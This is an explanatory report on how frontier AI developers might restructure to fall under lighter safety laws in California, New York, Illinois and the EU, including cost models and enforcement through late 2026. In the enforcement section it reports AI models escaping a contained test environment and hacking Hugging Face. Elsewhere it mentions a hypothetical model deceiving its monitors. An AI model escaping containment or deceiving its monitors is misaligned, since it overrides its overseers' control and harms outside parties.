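# Regulatory Arbitrage and Frontier AI Safety Rules in Markets with More Than One Regime

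## The safety rules in force and what brings a developer under them

Regulatory arbitrage means lawfully arranging a business so that the same activity falls under a lighter rule. Banks have done this for decades, but it has only recently become possible for companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models, because few binding safety rules for such models existed before 2025. By December 2026, California, New York and Illinois had each enacted a safety law for frontier developers, the companies that train models using more than an amount of computation set in the law (the compute threshold). The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that supply the EU with general-purpose AI models, which can do many kinds of task. The same few companies sell the same models in all of these territories and in many others that have no such law.

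Fireworks sales illustrate regulatory arbitrage and some related terms. Massachusetts bans the sale of fireworks to consumers, and neighbouring New Hampshire allows it. A dealer who closes a shop in Massachusetts and reopens a mile over the state line to serve the same customers has practised regulatory arbitrage without breaking any rule. A customer who hides fireworks under a blanket and drives them home to Massachusetts commits evasion, which is breaking a rule that applies, usually by hiding the facts that make it apply. Leakage is the part of a rule's effect that is lost because the activity moves to a place the rule does not cover, in this case the sales that moved from Massachusetts to New Hampshire. The two states form a split market, an area of largely free trade whose parts have different safety rules.

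The dealer's move works because the Massachusetts ban on sales depends on where the shop is. If it depended on where the customer lives, it would still cover the dealer's sales to Massachusetts residents after the move. Lawyers call the fact that brings a person or company under a law a connecting factor, and an AI developer's room for arbitrage depends largely on which connecting factors the safety laws use.

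### The stages of a frontier model's life

A developer first trains a model by running a very large number of chips for weeks or months in one or more data centres. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Smaller rounds of further training, such as fine-tuning on selected examples, usually follow. The developer stores the weights as files and can copy them over a network to another building or continent. Hosting means running the model on servers so that it can answer requests, often on machines that a cloud company owns. Release means offering the model to outsiders through an app, through an interface that lets customers' software send requests, or by publishing the weights. Internal deployment, the use of a model inside the company that made it, can begin months before release or happen without one.

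Each stage can be handled by a different company in a different place. For example, a developer could be chartered in Delaware and have its researchers in San Francisco. Using ordinary technology, it could rent training chips in Texas, keep the master copy of the weights in Virginia, answer European requests from servers in Finland, sign its European customers through an Irish subsidiary, and let engineers in London write code with an unreleased model.

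All three state laws define catastrophic risk broadly enough to cover most of these stages, since it can arise from a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a frontier model. But the duties fall on whoever trained the model. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, concludes that companies that only host, license, deploy or build on other people's models are not frontier developers in New York. California and Illinois also define a frontier developer by training, so the same conclusion should hold there. In the imagined case, all the duties under the state laws would fall on the developer, and none on the cloud companies in Texas and Finland.

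### Three state laws with a common core

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) came first. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025). The enacted text, available in the AGORA database of AI laws as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), has two thresholds. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun to train, a broadly capable model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. A large frontier developer is a frontier developer whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. Affiliates are companies that control the developer,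 that it controls, or that share a controller with it.

The heavier duties apply to large frontier developers. Each must write, publish and follow a frontier AI framework that explains how it decides whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe, what it does if one could, how it protects unreleased weights from theft and how it manages the risks of internal use. The statute defines a catastrophe as a single incident of certain kinds, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control, that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments they make of catastrophic risk from internal use, by default every three months.

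Every frontier developer, whatever its revenue, has lighter duties. It must publish a short transparency report when it releases a new model, and report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if someone's life is in imminent danger. It may not retaliate against safety staff who disclose serious dangers.

SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws set no level of risk above which a company may not release a model. California's Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation for a missing or misleading document, an unreported incident, or a company's breach of its own framework. A developer that escaped SB 53 would therefore avoid disclosure, reporting and liability for breaking its own framework. The civil penalty applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller ones have duties but face no such fine, although an employee who suffers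 retaliation can sue.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 after negotiating changes with lawmakers, and signed the amendment containing those changes on 27 March 2026, according to the Wiley law firm's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the original article with one close to California's law. The new article uses a revenue test instead of a compute-based one to identify large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and its thresholds match California's.

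The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and is stricter than California's in several respects. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred or learning enough to reasonably believe so. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file with a new office in the Department of Financial Services, New York's banking and insurance regulator. The statement names the company's principal owners. The company must renew it every two years and whenever ownership of the model changes, so a developer would have to disclose moving a model from one subsidiary to another. The office may consider further reporting requirements by regulation, so New York's rules could later diverge further from California's. New York's article has no section on whistleblowers.

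Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. A missing disclosure statement carries a separate penalty of $1,000 a day. As in California, only large frontier developers face the million-dollar penalties.

Illinois followed on 6 July 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (Illinois General Assembly). It has the same thresholds as the other two laws, the same maximum penalties as New York's and a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* that it goes a significant step beyond the other two by requiring an annual independent audit. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer must give the auditor all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted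 versions of published documents. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

The Illinois Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, but the duty to have a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins on the same day as the framework duty, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as large if that is later. The provisions on transparency reports and incident reports have no later start date, so they should apply from the start of 2027. For a year, then, a large developer's transparency report must summarise risk assessments made under a framework that Illinois does not yet require. This gap will matter little to a company that already has a framework for California.

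Lawyers disagree about the combined effect of the three laws. Levi and colleagues see an emerging patchwork. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a de facto national standard, on the grounds that frontier developers will deploy and operate their models in these three states as well as nationwide. The laws are closer to a national standard on who counts as a developer and what goes into a framework, but closer to a patchwork on audits, deadlines and registration. The claim of a national standard is also partly a forecast, since it assumes that no developer will find it worthwhile to treat one state differently from the rest.

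### The EU's duties for general-purpose models

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, puts its duties for general-purpose AI models on the provider, which is whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Under Article 53, a provider must keep technical documentation, give information to companies that build on the model, adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. These duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

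Providers of models with "systemic risk" have additional duties. Under Article 51, as published by the German consultancy DATUREX, a model is presumed to belong in this class once its training has used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, a tenth of the American figure. The European Commission can also designate a model on other grounds, including its number of users and level of autonomy, according to Hannes Snellman's *General-purpose AI models*. The provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model with methods that include adversarial testing, assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. Providers usually demonstrate compliance by following an approved code of practice. According to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, a provider that follows neither such a code nor a European harmonised standard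 must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act with effect from 27 July 2026. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendment's main effect was to postpone the duties for high-risk AI systems, a separate category covering uses such as recruitment and medical devices. The official text on EUR-Lex does not change the duties for general-purpose models (Articles 51 to 55), the fines for their providers (Article 101), or the paragraph of Article 2 that determines which providers the Act covers.

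The amendment gives the Commission's AI Office sole charge, with some exceptions, of supervising AI systems built on a general-purpose model when the same company or corporate group develops both. A developer that sells both a model and a chatbot built on it therefore deals mostly with one supervisor, instead of the authorities of the member states where its subsidiaries are located. The rewritten Article 56(6) also removes the Commission's power to give a code of practice general validity across the Union.

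Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider under Article 101 of the EU AI Act up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue would be $600 million, compared with $1 million for a first violation in New York.

| Law | Connecting factor | Compute and revenue thresholds | Main duties | Maximum penalty | Enforcer | Start date |
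|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Size; no place named | More than 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500m annual revenue, affiliates included | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 15 days, whistleblower protection | $1m per violation | Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Model developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state; size | Same as California | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours, disclosure statement every two years | $1m for the first violation, $3m for each later one; $1,000 a day for a missing disclosure statement | Attorney General; Department of Financial Services for disclosure statements | 1 January 2027 |
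| Illinois SB 315 | Size; for the disclosure statement, also activity in the state | Same as California | Framework, transparency reports, incident reports in 72 hours, annual audit, annual disclosure statement, whistleblower protection | Same as New York | Attorney General; state emergency management agency for disclosure statements | 1 January 2027; framework and audit 1 January 2028 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Placing the model on the EU market | No revenue threshold; extra duties presumed above 10²⁵ operations | Documentation, copyright policy, training summary; with systemic risk, also evaluation, mitigation, incident reports and security | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher | European Commission, through its AI Office | 2 August 2025; fines from 2 August 2026 |

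Great Britain has no statute that defines a frontier developer, sets a compute threshold or requires a developer to publish a safety framework. General laws on data protection, consumer rights and online safety apply to AI services as they do to other services. Northern Ireland differs because some EU product rules still apply there.

### Four connecting factors

Place of incorporation is the easiest connecting factor for a company to change, but none of the four laws uses it, so a developer that moved its charter from Delaware to Nevada would owe the same safety duties. New York and Illinois require large developers to list their names, offices and principal owners, but the duty to file arises from activity in the state, wherever the developer is incorporated. The AI Act applies to providers established inside or outside the EU, and those outside must appoint a representative within it.

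The place of development matters most in New York. Section 1425 limits the RAISE Act to frontier models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part in New ...". Davis Wright Tremaine describes the law as applying to developers who make their models available in New York, which is narrower than the statute. A model that a team in Manhattan helped to train would qualify even if nobody in the state could buy it. It is unsettled how small a part is enough, because the Act does not define "developed" or "operating". A round of fine-tuning probably counts, because the compute threshold includes it, but no court has ruled on this.

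The Illinois Act has similar wording, but only in Section 18, which covers the disclosure statement. Its sections on frameworks, audits and incidents mention no place. One reading is that those duties bind frontier developers everywhere, because the legislature wrote a local limit only where it wanted one. Another is that a court might infer that the whole Act covers only developers active in Illinois. The difference would matter only to a company that stayed out of Illinois.

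California's SB 53 goes furthest in defining who is covered without reference to location. Under the Act, a frontier developer is a person who has trained a frontier model, with no mention of where. Moving a training run from California to Texas would not change a company's status, and read literally, the definition covers even a firm that trained and sold only in Great Britain. A court would very likely require some link with California before enforcing the Act against such a firm, and Congress could pre-empt it, but neither limit would much help a company that operates in California.

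The EU's rules apply to models supplied on the EU market, wherever the provider trained them and whether or not it charges for them. Under a recital to the AI Act, the provider must also have a policy that respects EU copyright law, wherever it trained the model. A model that its developer uses only internally generally falls outside the EU's duties for models, whereas all three states require large developers to assess and report on internal use. Releasing a model to customers in New York is one of several links to the state that can each bring a developer under the RAISE Act. To stay outside the Act, a developer would have to keep its development, customers and servers out of New York.

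All three states use size to determine which developers their laws cover. The EU also uses computing power, but only to decide how heavy the duties are. Because the thresholds differ, a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would be presumed to carry systemic risk in the EU but would fall outside all three state laws, whatever its developer's revenue. California would require a developer with $400 million in revenue and a model trained with 2 × 10²⁶ operations to provide a transparency report and incident reports, but not a framework. Moving to another state changes neither the revenue nor the computing power. Dividing the company might, although the revenue test already includes every affiliate and the compute test applies to the person that trained the model.

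## When restructuring pays

A developer that could escape a safety law by rearranging its business would weigh what it saves against what the rearrangement costs. Restructuring pays when

C + V > M + R + p × F

with every amount measured over the same period, such as a year.

- C is the compliance cost saved, such as auditors' fees and the salaries of the people who write frameworks and reports.
- V is the value of earlier release: the sales that the rule would have delayed, and the customers who would have gone to a rival in the meantime.
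- M is the cost of moving, including legal fees, new data-centre contracts and the loss of staff who will not relocate.
- R is the revenue lost from customers whom the developer can no longer serve, or who leave because they distrust the new arrangement.
- p is the probability of a penalty and F its size, so p × F is the expected penalty.

Successful lawful arbitrage carries no penalty, but a developer can misjudge the law, for example by assuming that a fine-tuning team left in New York does not subject the company to the RAISE Act. Evasion has a higher probability of penalty, p, which depends mainly on how likely anyone is to find out.

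A developer can also comply only partly instead of restructuring. This costs nothing to arrange and saves some of C, but the developer faces an expected penalty. Where regulators rarely act, developers have less reason to restructure, because ignoring part of the rule is cheaper than escaping it.

### Paperwork, physical moves and leaving a market

A developer's cheapest response is to restructure on paper by reincorporating, creating a subsidiary to sign customers, or assigning a model to another company in the group. This achieves little against the current laws, since none of them depends on the place of incorporation and the states count affiliates' revenue. It can also give a regulator leverage. California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, was one of the officials who cleared OpenAI's 2025 restructuring. He obtained a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee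 to review each model, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays a Politico report.

Moving physical operations costs much more. Training needs chips, power and buildings that developers commit to years ahead, and moving out of the United States adds legal and practical obstacles. Moving helps only when a rule depends on where the work happens, as New York's partly does.

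A developer that leaves a market loses all its revenue there. Leaving the EU market is the surest way to avoid the AI Act's duties for models, but to avoid New York's rules, a developer would have to both leave that market and move its development work out of the state.

### An illustrative calculation

The figures in this example are assumptions chosen to show relative size. Suppose a developer has revenue of $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, and a rule makes it wait 60 days before releasing a new model. If it loses a tenth of its revenue during the wait, the delay costs 60 × $137 million × 0.1, or about $820 million. If publishing frameworks and reports costs $20 million a year, the delay costs about 41 times as much as a year of disclosure.

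The $820 million estimate could be too high, since some customers would buy later and lost revenue overstates lost profit. It could also be too low if a rival released first and kept the customers. Even a tenth of the estimate would be four times the cost of disclosure.

If this developer left a market to escape a disclosure rule, it would lose all its sales there and save at most $20 million. That is worthwhile only if the market brings in less than 0.04% of its revenue. The actual saving would usually be smaller, because the same documents serve several regimes. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers both SB 53 and the EU's code of practice, so OpenAI would still need to write it after withdrawing from California.

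A developer can also cut its compliance costs under SB 53 without moving anything. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes the law as trusting companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while government bodies check their claims. A company that finds its framework burdensome can therefore write a less demanding one more easily than it can move a laboratory, provided that it publishes the change and follows the new version.

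How much a delay encourages a developer to move depends on the connecting factor. If the 60-day wait applied only to sales in a territory with 5% of the developer's revenue, it would cost about $41 million, while leaving would cost $2.5 billion. The developer would probably wait there and release elsewhere on time. If the wait applied to any model trained in the territory, wherever it was sold, it would cost the full $820 million per release, which the developer could avoid by moving the training. Of the possible designs, a delay tied to the place of training therefore gives the strongest reason to move.

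None of the three state laws imposes such a wait. The EU comes closer. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models before release and restrict access to them (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Those powers apply to models sold in the EU, so moving training elsewhere would not avoid them.

### The leakage rate

If developers do move, a regulator can express the resulting leakage as a rate:

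leakage rate = activity gained outside the rule ÷ activity lost inside it

Suppose developers use 100 units of computing power a year for training in a state and 50 units elsewhere. After the state passes a strict rule, training there falls to 70 units and training elsewhere rises to 74. The state has lost 30 units and other places have gained 24, so the leakage rate is 24 ÷ 30, or 80%. Total training has fallen by only 6 units. A rate of 100% would mean that the rule had moved training without reducing it, and the rate could exceed 100% if cheap power at the new site led developers to train more than before.

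An 80% leakage rate does not show that the rule failed, because the calculation leaves out the 70 units that stayed and now operate under the rule. The rate also depends on which activity the regulator counts. A model trained outside the state can still be sold inside it, so training may move out while sales stay the same, and residents then use a model whose training the rule no longer covers. Economists have measured leakage in banking, but SB 53 has been in force for only eleven months, too short for a comparable estimate in AI.

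### Enforcement to December 2026

The value of p depends on what regulators do when someone alleges a breach. The first public allegation under SB 53 came in February 2026, about a month after the law took effect. The Midas Project, a non-profit watchdog, accused OpenAI of releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its own safety framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. The safeguards concern misbehaviour by the model itself, such as deception or sabotage of safety research.

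OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only when a model combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and that it believed this model lacked such autonomy. It conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the Attorney General's office would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. The dispute exposed a weakness in a law that enforces each company's own promises, because it is hard to prove that a company broke a vague one.

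A clearer test came in the summer. In May, OpenAI's new governance framework had committed the company to placing each new model in one of three risk tiers in each of four areas: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI had assigned no tiers in its major releases since then: the GPT-5.6 preview, GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Astra. The Midas Project alleged at least three breaches. OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied. It had assessed the models under an older internal framework that, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control.

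In July, OpenAI models escaped a contained test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open-source AI models. California said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*. But OpenAI did notify the EU of the hack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*, which also covers the Commission's response.

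Bonta nevertheless opened a formal investigation of the hack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI at the end of September. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* quotes Bonta as saying that developers who fail to prevent cyberattacks by their models "can and should be held legally accountable". By then OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations of misaligned activity by its models. None of this coverage reports a fine under SB 53.

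Other states acted without a frontier safety law. On 24 August, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack. On 14 October, according to Zweifel-Keegan in *The state enforcement playbook is already spreading beyond social media*, eight state attorneys general sued the company under laws against unfair and deceptive trade practices. They alleged that it had marketed ChatGPT as safe while accelerating safety testing. A developer that escaped SB 53 by restructuring would remove only that law's share of its expected penalty. It would still face claims like these wherever it had customers or caused harm.

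The EU moved faster once it had enforcement powers. On 24 August, three weeks after enforcement began, the Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported that the requests went to dozens of companies and covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright. On 11 September a Commission spokesman said that the Commission could also "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) called this statement new in connection with specific incidents.

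In November the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic how many incidents had occurred, where these had affected the EU and how the companies had changed their safety practices. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, also reported an open letter in which civil society groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament urged the EU to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines, and to build the capacity to check providers' claims about themselves. The Commission was thus still gathering information in late November, and Uuk reported no fine.

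These cases are too few and too recent to yield a value for p, but the two regimes' maximum fines are very different. For the developer in the example, three SB 53 violations at the maximum of $1 million each would cost about half an hour's revenue. Even if a single fine were certain, it would cost less than the $20 million needed for compliance. Under the AI Act, the maximum fine would be 3% of $50 billion, or $1.5 billion, so a 1.3% chance of that fine would make the expected penalty equal to the cost of compliance. A recall could cost more than the fine. The EU's penalties therefore give the developer a real reason to comply or leave, while California's influence must come mostly from publicity, lawsuits and the prospect of stricter laws.

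### Do diverging rules lower standards?

The inequality describes one company facing fixed rules, but governments can also change their rules to attract or keep companies. Critics fear a race to the bottom in which each government weakens its rules to match the others. American lawyers have long had a similar argument about Delaware's company law.

Lancieri, Edelson and Bechtold model the problem as a game with several moves. A government decides whether to regulate. Companies then comply or evade, which in this model means using loopholes or breaking rules. If they evade, the government tolerates it or steps up enforcement, for example by extending its law to conduct abroad. Finally, companies can withdraw from the market. The possible results in one country are no regulation, compliance, partial evasion or withdrawal.

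The model has four possible outcomes between countries. Countries can keep separate regimes and accept some arbitrage, or they can harmonise. Companies can adopt the strictest large market's rules everywhere, known as the Brussels effect. Or rules can diverge so far that companies build separate products for each territory. According to *AI regulation* (Lancieri et al., 2025), governments therefore face a trade-off, because tolerating differences invites arbitrage, while insisting on national rules to close every gap produces fragmentation. Companies can exploit this trade-off by playing governments against one another and capturing regulators (steering them towards the industry's interests).

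Writing in 2025, Lancieri and colleagues expected fragmentation, and saw the Trump administration's deregulation as an invitation to move operations to the United States. Later events fit this only partly. Congress did not enact the proposed ten-year ban on state AI regulation, and three large states passed laws with a common core, two of them inspired by SB 53, as Ziosi notes. The written rules, at least, have converged, and no state has yet offered developers a lighter frontier law to draw them away from California. The model could still prove right about stricter rules, since a state gives up little by copying a disclosure law but might lose investment if it copies a delay.

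OpenAI has supplied the best-known version of the warning that regulation drives development elsewhere. In a March 2025 submission to the US government, quoted in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), it warned of "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The implied argument is that rules that slow American developers will hand the lead to developers outside their reach. The paper also cites a 2023 Reuters report that OpenAI might leave the EU if regulation there proved too burdensome. Three years later, OpenAI had not left. It had written a framework around the EU's code and was answering the Commission's questions. The threat may still have influenced the law while legislators were drafting it, and OpenAI's later compliance is little evidence either way.

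Abiri uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that countries must give up safety oversight to win the AI race, and disputes its three assumptions. The first is that deregulation gives a country a lasting lead. Abiri replies that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from nine to two percent in thirteen months, so any lead gained by cutting rules would soon vanish. The second is that regulation slows innovation. Abiri cites companies that say clear governance rules streamlined their work, and research on environmental regulation, including a 2017 review that found generally small effects on competitiveness. The third is that deregulation improves national security, but Abiri argues that it also spreads tools for cyberattacks and biological weapons to adversaries.

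The argument about short-lived leads is strong for governments but weak for companies. A two-month lead may do nothing for national security and still be worth $820 million to the developer in the example, so a company can have good reason to lobby or move even if its country gains nothing. The environmental evidence shows that rules need not drive firms away, but it mostly concerns factories, whereas a developer can copy a finished model to another country in hours.

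Companies sometimes push for stricter rules. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI called for SB 53 to go further in August 2026, a year after lobbying against the bill. The request came a month after its models hacked Hugging Face. One expert told Fortune that a stricter law might also protect OpenAI's head start by hindering competitors. In terms of the inequality, a rule that costs a developer $20 million can be worth having if it costs a smaller rival a larger share of its revenue.

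Industry influence was more obvious in Washington that autumn. Duball reports that OpenAI and other companies accepted a non-binding White House framework with more internal oversight and independent auditing, and that Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, circulated the preliminary version before the companies met President Trump. Lancieri and colleagues had warned that companies might bring about harmonisation on their own terms. The framework partly fits that warning, since a regulated company drafted it and no one can enforce it. However, its commitments go beyond the requirements of SB 53, which does not require an independent audit.

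## Dividing the developer into separate companies

The most direct way to restructure on paper is to divide the developer into several companies. Each of the four laws places its duties on a particular company, so a group that separates training from hosting and sales might hope that the duties will fall on a company with little revenue, or that some will fall on nobody.

In a hypothetical group, a holding company called ParentCo owns all the shares in three other companies. TrainCo employs the researchers and has trained a model using 5 × 10²⁶ operations. HostCo keeps the weights and runs the servers. DeployCo sells customers in the United States and Europe access to the model. Last year DeployCo had $10 billion in revenue and paid TrainCo $400 million for the right to sell the model.

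### One group under four laws

California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as "a person who has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model". Of the sister companies, only TrainCo fits that description, so it must produce the framework, transparency reports, incident reports and summaries of risk from internal use. The framework must describe how TrainCo protects unreleased weights, even though HostCo holds them. If HostCo's security falls short of what TrainCo promised in the framework, TrainCo has violated the framework.

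It is less certain whether TrainCo must publish a transparency report. SB 53 requires a frontier developer to publish one when it deploys a new model, which means making the model available "to a third party". The law does not define a third party. If DeployCo counts as one, TrainCo must publish the report when it hands over the model. If not, TrainCo can argue that it never deploys anything because DeployCo makes the sales, and DeployCo has no duty to report because it is not a frontier developer. A court would probably reject this argument because TrainCo reaches the public through a company with the same owner. New York and Illinois define deployment in nearly the same way.

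The split also weakens two lesser protections. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it. If HostCo's engineers notice that the model has been deceiving the systems that monitor it, TrainCo could argue that its 15 days start only when HostCo tells it. SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to retaliate against safety staff who disclose a serious danger to public safety. HostCo is not a frontier developer, so its security engineers would have to rely on California's older whistleblower law, which mainly protects employees who report a breach of the law. An engineer who reported a danger that broke no law would therefore be less protected at HostCo than at TrainCo.

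New York's amended text, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), also puts the main duties on TrainCo. It defines a "person" to include a joint venture and any "group of persons acting in concert". The Attorney General could therefore argue that TrainCo, HostCo and DeployCo are together one person that trains, hosts and sells the model. This reading would defeat the argument about third parties. Illinois defines a person the same way, but SB 53's list of definitions does not include the term.

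TrainCo would also have to file New York's disclosure statement. If the group is privately held, the statement must name everyone who beneficially owns 5% or more of TrainCo or did so in the previous five years. If the parent is publicly traded, the statement need only name owners of 50% or more. The penalty of $1,000 a day for a missing statement applies to "any person" who develops, deploys or operates a large frontier model in the state, so HostCo and DeployCo might also face it.

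In Illinois, TrainCo must hire the independent auditor. The law does not restrict the auditor to TrainCo's own files, so the auditor should be able to see HostCo's security records. The ban on financial interests between auditor and developer does not mention affiliates, so read literally, it would let TrainCo hire an auditor in which DeployCo owned shares. That arrangement would be hard to defend, because the audit must still follow generally accepted standards and its report must list conflicts of interest among the personnel.

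The EU reaches a similar result through the AI Act's definition of a provider, which is a body that "develops" a general-purpose model, or has one developed, "and places it on the market … under its own name or trademark". The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) apply this definition to several arrangements. TrainCo is the provider if it develops the model and supplies it to DeployCo in the EU, but DeployCo is the provider if it commissions the model from TrainCo and places it on the market itself. A company that only hosts someone else's model in an online repository is not a provider, which suggests that HostCo would not be one. If TrainCo supplies the model to DeployCo outside the EU and DeployCo builds it into a chatbot for European customers, TrainCo is still the provider unless it has clearly excluded use in the EU.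 The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

The group can thus influence which of its companies is the provider, but it cannot arrange to have none. Its choice might affect the maximum fine. If TrainCo is the provider and the Commission counts only TrainCo's turnover of $400 million, 3% is $12 million, so the €15 million alternative applies. If DeployCo is the provider, the maximum is 3% of $10 billion, or $300 million. Article 101 mentions the provider's turnover but not that of its affiliates. In competition cases the Commission counts the turnover of the whole economic group, and it could argue for the same approach here, but no court has ruled on this.

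| Law | TrainCo | HostCo | DeployCo | What the split might remove |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | All duties of a large frontier developer | None | None | Transparency report, on one reading; special whistleblower protection outside TrainCo |
| New York RAISE Act | All duties, including the disclosure statement | Possibly the daily penalty for a missing statement | Same as HostCo | Little, if the three companies count as one person |
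| Illinois SB 315 | All duties, including the audit | Possibly the daily penalty for a missing statement | Same as HostCo | Special whistleblower protection outside TrainCo, unless the three count as one person |
| EU AI Act | Provider, if it supplies the model to DeployCo | None | Provider, if it commissions the model and sells it under its own name | No duty, but possibly most of the maximum fine |

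### How the affiliate clause works

TrainCo's own revenue of $400 million is below the $500 million threshold for a large frontier developer, but all three states also count affiliates' revenue. They define an affiliate as "a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with a specified person". ParentCo controls both TrainCo and DeployCo, so the states add DeployCo's $10 billion to TrainCo's revenue. Adding another holding company between them would not change this, because the definition covers indirect control through any number of intermediaries.

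A developer could more easily have avoided New York's original Act by splitting into separate companies. The Act defined a large developer as one that had spent over $100 million on computation across all its frontier models, including over $5 million on at least one of them, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A group could have tried to spread its training among five subsidiaries that spent $80 million each. Under the amended test, each of the five that trained a frontier model would be a large frontier developer if the group's revenue passed $500 million.

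However, the clause adds up the companies' revenue but not their computation. Suppose TrainCo trains a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and passes it to a sister company, which continues the training with another 6 × 10²⁵. The finished model has taken 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations and is a frontier model. But California's definition of a frontier developer also requires that the person "has used, or intends to use" that much computing power, and neither company meets that condition. The Attorney General could reply that the statute counts "the original training run" without saying who must have run it. In New York and Illinois, the wording about persons acting in concert further weakens the scheme. Even so, relay training of this kind is a wholly owned group's best literal argument for escaping SB 53 altogether.

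### Companies with no common controller

None of the three states defines control. A parent that owns all the shares clearly has it, and an investor with 5% and no special rights does not. Companies with arrangements between these extremes may not be affiliates, even though money, staff and models pass between them.

Suppose three technology companies each own a third of a joint venture, and none can direct it alone. The venture trains a frontier model and charges each owner $150 million a year to use it. With revenue of $450 million, it is a frontier developer but not a large one. It must produce short transparency reports and incident reports, but it needs no framework or audit and does not face the million-dollar penalties. New York and Illinois could treat the owners as acting in concert, while California would have to show that one of them controlled the venture or had itself initiated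 the training. The EU has no revenue threshold for these duties, and the Commission's guidelines say that the provider is usually the consortium's coordinator, or else the consortium itself. Each owner would give up sole control of its most valuable product to save perhaps $20 million a year in compliance costs, so they are unlikely to form the venture because of a safety law alone.

Hiring an unrelated laboratory with low revenue works less well, because the fee counts toward the laboratory's revenue. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), frontier systems cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars to produce, so a laboratory paid to build one could pass $500 million in revenue from that contract alone. The client could supply the chips and pay a smaller fee, but the client would then look more like the person who "initiated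 the training". In the EU, a client that has a model developed and places it on the market is the provider.

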